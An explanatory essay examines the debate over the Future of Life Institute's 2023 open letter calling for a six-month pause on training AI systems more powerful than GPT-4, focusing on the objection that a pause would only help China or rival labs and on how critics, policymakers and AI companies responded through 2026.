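# The objection that a six-month AI pause would only help China or rival labs: the debate over the 2023 open letter

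## The letter and whom it asked to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on the developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence to stop training stronger systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Many others replied that a pause would only pass the work and the lead to China, or to whichever company chose not to stop. Writers on ethics call this a replaceability argument, because it depends on who would replace a person who declines to act. The argument's strength here depends on what FLI asked for and whom it asked, which critics did not always consider.

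### The request

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that "all AI labs" immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI had released on 14 March. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

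These conditions bear directly on the objection. In a verifiable pause, each lab can check that its rivals have stopped. A pause among all key actors also includes more than the most conscientious ones. If the labs failed to agree, FLI wanted governments to act; it did not ask a willing lab to keep pausing alone. The word "immediately" makes this somewhat unclear, because a lab cannot both stop at once and wait for everybody else, and FLI did not say what a single willing lab should do in the meantime.

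The pause was narrow in scope. Labs could go on selling and refining their existing systems, and FLI wanted them to focus their research on making those systems more accurate, transparent and robust. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any complying system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would enforce them. Policymakers would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing hardware, write liability rules and fund safety research. FLI conceded within days that this work would take longer than six months, so six months is best read as a minimum.

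FLI drew part of its case from a statement OpenAI had made that February. In it, the company foresaw a time when the most advanced efforts might "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. FLI quoted the passage and replied, "That point is now." Like OpenAI, FLI had in mind an agreement among developers.

In a news report of 29 March, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, Kahn (2023) pointed out that FLI had not explained how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also criticised the lack of a measure of power, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the letter lacked "technical nuance", as Fortune (2023) recalled two months later. On 31 March, the Future of Life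 Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed measuring a model's power by the amount of computation.

### Training runs and the compute threshold

Developers produce a language model in a training run, a very long computation. Specialised chips process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. People can then use the finished model repeatedly, and each use takes little computation. FLI's proposed pause covered training runs but not the use of finished models.

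Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates it at about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 21 million billion billion, based on the hardware OpenAI probably used and how long the run lasted. Epoch AI classes this estimate as low-precision.

One of FLI's two reasons for choosing compute was that it tracks capability. In the FAQ, FLI wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a run as a good proxy for a model's power, and suggested that a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lends this some support. It says the company predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Such forecasts are possible only if performance rises fairly regularly with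 compute, at least for models built by the same methods.

The other reason was practical. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published in April, argues that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because compute is simple to measure and few firms supply the advanced chips. A run on the scale of GPT-4 ties up thousands of those chips for months. A compute threshold also suits a pause because a lab knows before it starts a run whether it will exceed the threshold, whereas nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained.

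The proposal still had gaps. FLI never put a number on the threshold, and setting it at GPT-4's level would have required a figure that only OpenAI had. FLI itself expected better chips and algorithms to reduce the resources needed for training. As methods improved, a fixed compute threshold would gradually let stronger models through, though this matters less over six months than over several years. Governments nevertheless adopted the idea. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the first such threshold in law or policy to a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union followed in its AI Act of 2024 with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated total.

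Any threshold near GPT-4's level would have applied to few companies. FLI said its request was addressed to "a very small pool of actors". Cost and scale were both barriers. Altman said training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). GPT-4 took roughly eight times as much compute as the next largest known model, Google's Minerva, and about seventy times as much as OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, according to an estimate that FLI reproduced in its April paper. Among the models that Epoch AI lists above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, only GPT-4 existed in March 2023.

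Only one company had reached GPT-4's level, and any rival had to match GPT-4 before going beyond it. FLI did not list the labs it meant. The plausible candidates were OpenAI, funded by Microsoft; Google and its subsidiary DeepMind; and, less certainly, Meta and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers. Whether any Chinese developer belonged among them is disputed.

### Who wrote it, and who signed

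FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to FLI, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign. Elon Musk, whose name dominated the headlines, was among them. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, but FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting.

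The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* ranks the new model first among the five that the group then tracked. FLI had been approaching researchers privately for weeks and planned to keep the letter under embargo, but someone shared it early on social media. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* found that pranksters had signed as Altman, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. FLI published the letter on Tuesday 28 March, and most of the press covered it the next day, the date Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives for the signing.

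The FAQ followed on 31 March and the policy paper on 12 April. The Future of Life Institute counted the six months from the date on the letter, so its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) marked their end on 22 September 2023.

Early signature counts differ widely. On 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000 on the same day. The most likely explanation is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had stopped displaying new names while it checked them. A copy of the letter from 5 May has 27,565 signatures, and FLI's web page for the letter now shows 31,810.

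Who signed the letter matters more to the replaceability objection than how many people did. Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the prominent signatories include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Nobody from OpenAI had signed when Vice reported on the letter. Narayan, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* that an FLI spokesperson had confirmed to Reuters that Altman had not signed. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes no head of a company that could train a successor to GPT-4.

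The companies FLI most needed were therefore all non-signatory labs, developers whose leaders had not signed and which no promise among signers would bind. If every signer had paused and nobody else had, the pause would probably not have stopped any of the runs FLI was worried about. When Kahn reported the story, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, and an Anthropic spokesperson called the debate helpful without committing the company to anything. Support inside the labs became more visible later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described staff asking Washington for help with a slowdown plan.

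For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signers and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of an actual six-month pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause improbable, partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious".

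The sample is too small and self-selected to represent the tens of thousands who signed later. But it shows that some supporters knew that rivals might not pause, and signed anyway because they thought a public warning was worth making.

### The objection and its two claims

Critics also accused FLI of feeding hype about AI, neglecting harms that existing systems already cause, and inviting governments to control a technology they do not understand. Those complaints are independent of the one about rivals.

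The replaceability objection is older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the thought that it would be better if nobody did a certain kind of work, but that "it would make no difference if I do it". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) introduces his discussion with the example of a chemist who turns down a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, which somebody else then takes. Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) states the principle behind such cases, which is that the consequences of a decision are the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise.

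Todd also complicates the argument by pointing out that whoever takes a job that someone else refused leaves another post to be filled, so the full effect of a refusal includes a chain of job changes. Similarly, a lab that takes over a paused rival's customers or engineers has to divert effort from its previous work, and "someone else will do it" seldom describes everything that changes.

The objection to the letter is that if one developer stops, another will do the same work, so a pause would be useless or harmful. The futility claim is that others would build the same systems anyway. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the company Landing AI, came close to this claim when he wrote that there was "no realistic way" to stop every team without government intervention. The harm claim is that a pause would give an advantage to developers who are less careful or more hostile than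 those who stop. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* quotes Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, warning against "allowing China to gain an advantage".

People often conflate these claims, but they depend on different facts. The futility claim holds only if somebody outside the pause is able and willing to train a system beyond GPT-4 in roughly the time the pause lasts. If nobody can, the pause causes real delay, whatever its other faults. The harm claim can hold even if nobody overtakes the leader, because a rival may gain simply by narrowing the gap. It requires a reason to think that the narrower gap is dangerous and would outlast the pause, and a judgement that this particular rival is worse than the leader.

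The claim that a pause would change nothing is also in tension with the claim that it would do damage. If a rival replaces the paused lab so completely that nothing else changes, the pause does damage only if it matters who builds the system. Anyone who makes both claims is in effect arguing that who builds a system matters more than when it arrives.

FLI asked for a joint pause, in which all the developers able to train such systems stop together. Castro warned about a unilateral pause, in which the United States and its allies stop and China does not. Much of the argument about rival companies is also about a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops while others continue. Neither objection applies to a joint pause on FLI's terms, because every developer able to train such systems would stop.

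Critics reasonably answer that a joint pause was never on offer, so the call, if anyone heeded it, would have produced a unilateral pause by the most scrupulous labs. That may be right, but it depends on whether labs and governments could have reached an agreement and checked on one another. Evidence about how quickly a Chinese lab could have matched GPT-4 does not settle that question. FLI was partly responsible for the confusion, because it left "key actors" undefined and did not say which governments should impose a moratorium. Its FAQ also answered the worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up, which matters only if some of them stay outside the pause.

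## The argument that a pause would help China

In an interview that the Australian Financial Review published on 6 April 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reported that he also raised concerns similar to those of the letter's supporters. Schmidt thought people might be understating the dangers, because large language models develop behaviour "we don't understand" as they grow. He also feared a race to the bottom in which companies "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

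Schmidt wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible and agree on "appropriate guardrails". He expected any government response to be "clumsy" because few officials understood the technology. He added that governments would impose their own standards if companies could not agree, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*. His case against the letter therefore depended heavily on China, but he said little about the country beyond "China is very smart, they know what they are doing."

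### Four premises

Other critics supplied more of the reasoning, though seldom step by step. Put together, their statements amount to four premises:

1. China would not stop if American labs did.
2. Chinese developers were close enough to the frontier to gain from a six-month American pause.
3. A lead in AI brings military and economic power, or the right to set norms that other countries follow.
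4. Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than American leadership.

China's refusal to stop would do no harm by itself. The harm claim also needs the other three premises.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, said on 29 March that the United States would be holding itself back unless the Chinese Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing", according to Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense*. His condition is close to FLI's own conditions for a pause, but he doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause on foreign competitors.

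Daniel Petre, a veteran technology investor, asked whether other countries would follow if the big American companies magically stopped: "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop? Or the Russians?" Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, took the remark from the Australian Financial Review. Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would keep going and use the time for strategic advantage, but he did not cite any refusal by China to pause.

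Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government, gave a better reason when he testified on 19 April to a Senate subcommittee on which Rounds was the senior Republican. He thought it "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A government that cannot check on its rival has a reason to carry on even if the rival is sincere, so this argument does not depend on guessing what Beijing intends. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that governments unable to revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine would not manage to cooperate on AI.

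The critics gave much less support for the premise that China was close enough to the United States to benefit from a pause. Richards pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to Ernie Bot, the chatbot that the search company Baidu had launched in March. But the plan was not evidence of capability, and Prakash noted that Ernie Bot's launch had disappointed investors so badly that Baidu lost $3 billion in market value. At the Senate hearing, Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Shift5, cited a 2021 warning by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends continued. A decade is twenty times as long as the proposed pause, and neither Richards nor Lospinoso estimated how much China would gain in six months.

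Rounds told the hearing that AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition". Some of the evidence that day suggested that FLI's proposal would do less immediate military harm than this implied. Rounds cited the loitering munitions used in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, which he said had chosen targets without a human order. Those weapons predate GPT-4, and a pause on training its successors would not have covered them. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces, said that nobody could yet use a leading language model on a secret American network. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reported that Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said two weeks later that most of the demand for AI he heard about was "simply solved by clean data and a dashboard".

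A delay to the next models would not have done much harm, in the short run, to a military that could barely use the existing ones. But Rounds was thinking further ahead. If general-purpose models become as important as he expected, a lead in training them could eventually become a military lead.

Sankar thought the larger loss might be influence over norms. China had said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and not help overthrow the state, and he worried that models built under such rules could become "the standard AI for the world". Matheny also wanted democracies to lead on norms, but he thought guardrails would help them keep that lead, since allies were looking to the United States for guidance on safety.

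In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen made the fullest case that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its central claim, that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". His reason was that China views AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to spread that use around the world. Richards quotes earlier testimony to Congress in which Schmidt made a similar point, asking his audience to imagine technology "imbued with Chinese values, not American values" shaping how people think and teach.

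### Weighing China's gain against the danger

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a pause has a disadvantage. To conclude that the United States should not pause, a critic must also believe that this disadvantage outweighs any gain in safety. The critics had very different reasons for believing this.

Some critics thought a pause would do little for safety. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, his statement for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro said FLI had no evidence of an "unprecedented existential risk" and that the real danger for most people was getting AI too late. Andreessen argued that AI has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill anyone. On these views, even a small gain for China would make a pause a mistake. This argument will not persuade someone who shares FLI's fear of losing control of AI, because an uncontrollable system is dangerous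 whichever country builds it.

Other critics took the danger more seriously but doubted that six months would reduce it. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", and Matheny found it unclear how anyone would use the time. Cowen thought nobody could predict the long-run effects of such a radical technology, and that the era of stability Americans were used to was ending anyway. He thought AI offered a chance of "extending American hegemony just a bit more". He suggested that waiting might bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

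Schmidt's position is harder to assess, because the reports of his interview do not explain why China's gain should outweigh a danger he thought might be worse than people were saying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, dealt with the conflict more directly that April. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* he called advanced AI in effect "the most powerful weapon man has ever created". He concluded that America must beat China and also learn to control the weapon, which he thought it was not on course to do. He proposed a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, with independent monitoring of the labs.

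### A narrower gap or a lost lead

The argument that a pause would help China has a weak version, in which China narrows the gap but remains behind, and a strong version, in which China overtakes the United States.

Whether a follower would overtake a leader that paused for six months depends on the lag, the number of months by which the follower's best model trails the leader's. If the follower keeps advancing at the leader's earlier pace, the pause reduces a lag of L months to L − 6, so the follower overtakes only if L was less than six. With a lag of eighteen months, the leader would still be a year ahead when it resumed.

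The investor Bill Ackman made the weak version of the argument. In a tweet included in Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*, he wrote that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up". He compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project and letting the Nazis catch up. Castro's warning about letting China "gain an advantage", Schmidt's about benefiting China, and Richards's talk of a strategic advantage are also consistent with China staying behind. Petre's remark fits neither version, because he said only that China and Russia would continue.

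US defence officials tended to make the strong version of the argument. On 3 May Martell said, "if we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership", and stressed that he meant it strongly. At the same conference John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that potential adversaries would not stop. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) reported that by 24 May Sherman was warning that a pause risked ceding AI hegemony to China or Russia. Since he named Russia as well as China, he seems to have been making a general point about adversaries more than estimating who could soon have trained a successor to GPT-4.

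In March, Rounds feared a "six months to a year disadvantage", which could mean either a smaller American lead or an actual deficit. A six-month pause would create a full year's disadvantage only if Chinese developers moved faster than American ones had, or if the American labs were slow to restart. At the April hearing he went further, saying that competitors would "leap ahead of us". Lospinoso agreed that the United States would fall behind, while Sankar warned against "ceding our nascent advantage".

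The weak version is easier to defend because it assumes only that China would keep working during a pause. It also gives someone worried about safety a reason to oppose a pause in 2023. A country well ahead of its rivals can spend some months testing a dangerous model before release without losing its lead. If it has already used those months on a pause, it will have fewer left later, when the models are more powerful. But this is an argument about when to pause, and anyone who makes it should be willing to say what would justify a later pause.

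### What the critics wanted instead

The critics' alternatives ranged from faster development to government controls on training.

| Critic | Office or interest | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes US competitiveness in AI | Voluntary guardrails that companies agree among themselves |
| Rounds | Senate AI caucus leader | Continued development unless China shows that it is stopping |
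| Petre | Technology investor | None in the remarks that Meyer quotes |
| Castro | Director of a centre within an industry-funded think tank | Faster progress in all branches of AI research |
| Richards | US Chamber of Commerce | Continued research under national risk guidelines, with joint work among allies |
| Ackman | Hedge fund manager | Continued development |
| Sherman and Martell | Pentagon officials responsible for technology and AI | Continued development, with tools to detect AI used for persuasion |
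| Sankar | Executive at a defence software supplier | Rapid military adoption, backed by at least 5 percent of the budget |
| Matheny | Head of RAND, which manages federally funded research centres | Licensing, chip export controls and mandatory reporting of large training runs |
| Cowen | Economist who has funded some alignment research | Continued development alongside alignment work |
| Andreessen | Venture capitalist | Freedom for companies to build, with AI as a defence against misuse |

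Schmidt's chairmanship matters because his organisation exists to strengthen America's position in the competition he described. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop Guardrails for AI* (2023) reported the role alongside the interview. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) reported that his essay proposed using more AI against AI-assisted crime. Several of the others would also have gained money or influence from faster AI development. These interests are a reason to check their factual claims, particularly about how close China was, but they do not make the premises false.

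Matheny's testimony deserves more weight than most because he opposed the pause and still gave an argument for it. He thought AI-designed cyber or biological weapons would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries could not steal their models. If he was right about theft, training a stronger model before the lab can protect it could help China more than a pause would.

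His other proposals also weaken the China argument. One is export controls on chips, which the United States had introduced in October 2022 to delay China's access to high-performance computing. The better such controls work, the less China could gain on the United States during a pause. Another is mandatory reporting of large training runs, which would give the government some of the information it would need to supervise a pause at home.

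### Later uses of the argument

In 2023 politicians did not yet split neatly by party over the argument. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, agreed with Rounds that adversaries would "certainly continue" development. But JD Vance, then a Republican senator and now vice-president, told Fox News he was inclined to agree with Musk and Wozniak, because "these guys know what they're talking about". Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator, also urged caution.

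In September 2026 Republican leaders used the argument against a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose essay of 12 September argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Three days after the essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs held accountable for what they create but also stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the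 Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relays both statements from Reuters.

Amodei had asked companies to slow progress, which is less than the moratorium Johnson rejected. He had also tried to limit China's gain. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machinery out of Chinese hands, and called for tougher action against smugglers and the remote use of data centres abroad. These measures did not satisfy Leavy (2026), who sided with President Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and thought Trump's instincts on technology were often correct.

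The chip restrictions also made it harder to argue that China might join the slowdown. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and Chinese experts told Global Times that both American camps wanted to contain China. Critics of a slowdown can cite this reaction as a sign that China would not take part, but it is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer on equal terms, because the essay called for Washington to cut off China's supply of chips.

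## How the AI companies answered, and the argument that a rival would take the lead

Microsoft was still declining to comment to Fortune on 31 March, but by 13 April someone at each of the leading American developers (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic) had spoken publicly about the letter. None of the five agreed to pause. Their reasons differed, and fewer than one might expect concerned a rival taking the lead.

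### Google and DeepMind

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came closest to stating the corporate argument. In an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork published on 31 March, he said he liked the spirit of the letter but could not see how a pause would work. Kevin Roose, one of the hosts, suggested that Pichai could simply email his engineers and tell them to take a six-month break. Pichai answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

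Roose called this a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all stopped but each loses by stopping alone. Pichai had ruled out a unilateral pause by Google but not FLI's fallback, a government-imposed pause, so the two sides were closer than they seemed. Still, he did not ask any government to act or say that Google would support a moratorium. He also praised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out voluntary rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. That example fits poorly with his rejection of a unilateral pause, because the biologists began restraining themselves before any government made them.

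Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's subsidiary DeepMind, told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby why he had refused to support the letter. Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, that he objected to it fiercely. "Who would have stopped development? Just people who signed?" Hassabis asked. He thought a useful pause would need the whole world, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it. *WilliamKiely's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

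His first question is partly circular, because he was one of the lab heads who had not signed. His signature would not have bound OpenAI, but it would have added one of the few labs that mattered to the list of signers. *Request to AGI organizations*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after the letter, counted seven DeepMind research scientists and engineers among the signers, none from Anthropic and probably none from OpenAI.

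The question about monitoring is harder to answer, and it would have remained whatever Hassabis did. He proposed an answer himself in July 2026, when he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

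### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman gave his main response on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said there were "parts of the thrust that I really agree with", and mentioned that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety after training it and before releasing it. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) also quotes him calling the letter "sort of silly", but he was referring to what he said was an error in an earlier version, the claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he told the audience. In the press accounts of the event, he did not argue that a rival would overtake OpenAI.

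Altman described OpenAI's delay in releasing a finished model, whereas FLI wanted labs to delay training the next one. He also complained that the letter left out safety issues raised by OpenAI "doing other things on top of GPT-4." The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, which let the model use the web and other software. The criticism was fair, because a halt to new training runs would not have stopped a company from making an existing model more capable by giving it tools.

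Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 contradicted Morgan Stanley analysts, who had concluded in February from sales of graphics cards that training was under way. On 16 May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. If so, a pause would have delayed GPT-5 very little and given rivals little extra chance to take the lead. But FLI's proposed limit covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) pointed out that Altman gave no sign of pausing OpenAI's other work.

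Anthropic's spokesperson, who had welcomed the debate without taking a side, referred Kahn to a post on AI safety that the company had already published. Dario Amodei was more direct on the Logan Bartlett podcast that October. He rejected the extreme of building and releasing everything as fast as possible. He had some sympathy with people who found the technology frightening and wanted to stop building it, indefinitely or for a fixed time, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". He published his own call for the industry to slow down almost three years later.

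One commenter on *Request to AGI organizations* suggested that the labs were quiet for legal reasons, since competitors who discuss slowing down together may break antitrust law. The commenter recalled that regulators had raided fashion companies after the companies talked about slower fashion cycles. Antitrust concerns could explain some of the labs' caution, though no lab gave them as a reason at the time.

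At the end of May, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new text got rid of "that contentious pause business altogether". Disbelief in the danger therefore does not explain why the three stayed away from the first letter. They may have feared losing ground or thought a pause was the wrong remedy. Their signatures on the second statement do not show which, because it did not require anyone to stop anything.

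### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference in Washington on 12 April that he did not expect anyone to pause. Capelouto (2023), in *Microsoft president*, quotes his objection that a pause "does nothing if everything pauses, including the world of regulation". FLI had asked policymakers to speed up while the labs held back. Smith agreed with the first part, and wanted people to ask what they would like to get done in six months and then speed up law and regulation.

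He also said of a slowdown, "I don't think China's going to jump on that bandwagon" (CNN, 2023), and he wanted the United States at least to keep pace with the rest of the world. He suggested an executive order under which the government would buy AI services only from companies that followed safety protocols. This would put the same pressure on every American company that wanted government business, including Microsoft's competitors.

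When Fortune asked Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, about the letter, he hardly used the argument that a rival would take the lead. Mathews (2023), in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*, reports that he respected the signers, who included a few Microsoft engineers, but found the request "very ill-defined" and wanted to know which aspects of the work should stop and why. He thought six months was too short to mean much, and preferred "an acceleration of research and development" that would help people understand the models.

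Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied publicly on 7 April 2023 at an online event with Andrew Ng called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun objected on principle. He thought the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", and that governments should regulate products but leave research and development alone. He would stop a product if a small trial revealed real harm. He also allowed that OpenAI was now doing product development, so whether to stop its work "is a question".

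LeCun expected human-level AI to be decades away and compared safety work on it to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. His case did not depend on who would take the lead. The nearest he came to that argument was saying that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. Ng had already doubted that anyone could stop every team, and he now cited competition between labs and between countries as a reason.

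### Gates, Hoffman and Mostaque

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Reuters on 3 April that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". He was speaking for himself, in his first public comments on the subject since the letter (Rigby, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*). His objection was to a unilateral pause, which FLI had not proposed. He also wondered who "could stop, and would every country in the world agree to stop" (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). These questions were more relevant, because FLI had left both points open.

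Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI start-up Inflection, argued that bad actors would ignore a pause while good ones fell behind, according to City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'*. Business Insider reported that he mocked the idea that one could "issue a letter and every human being is going to stop". Six months after the letter, he was still annoyed by what he took to be its suggestion that only the signers cared about humanity. He called this "virtue signaling" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* and said it hurt the cause.

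Hoffman also suspected some signers of wanting to gain from a pause. On CNBC that April he described their attitude as "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", a remark Business Insider later quoted. The suspicion was reasonable in Musk's case, since he had reportedly just bought thousands of graphics processors for an AI project. It also complicates the charge that a pause would favour reckless outsiders, because companies trailing OpenAI stood to benefit whether they were careful or not. One of them was Hoffman's own start-up, Inflection, so he was arguing against a pause that might have helped it, though he also sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

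Emad Mostaque of Stability AI did sign the letter. His company had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion and had no model of GPT-4's scale, so the pause would not have interrupted any training run it was likely to start. His signature showed that the head of an AI company could support a pause in public, but not whether a company with a frontier model at stake would do the same.

### A rival under the same law

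Applied to companies, the replaceability objection is that a careful lab should keep going because a competitor would otherwise take its place at the frontier. The argument depends on at least one competitor being able and willing to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 during the pause. It also depends on that competitor keeping the customers, researchers and investment it won, and handling the technology worse than the lab that stopped.

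There was good evidence that competitors would want to continue. Tim Hwang was chief executive of FiscalNote, a data company that was supplying information to ChatGPT. He told Meyer that the largest technology companies were in "an arms race of tens of billions of dollars", and that one could hardly tell a whole industry to stop making money. Pichai also implied that a company that stopped could not count on the others to stop too.

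The last assumption had much less support. Pichai, Altman and Smith did not name a less careful American competitor, and Hoffman spoke only of bad actors in general. The assumption also cannot hold for every lab at once, because if Google and OpenAI each believe the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong. A company that loses its lead to an equally careful competitor suffers a commercial loss, which matters to its shareholders but gives the public no reason to oppose the pause.

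The argument about rival companies also differs greatly from the one about China. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all American, so one government could order them all to stop on the same day, inspect their data centres and fine any that cheated. No authority can do that to the United States and China together. A binding order would remove the difficulty Pichai described, since no company would have to stop while the others carried on.

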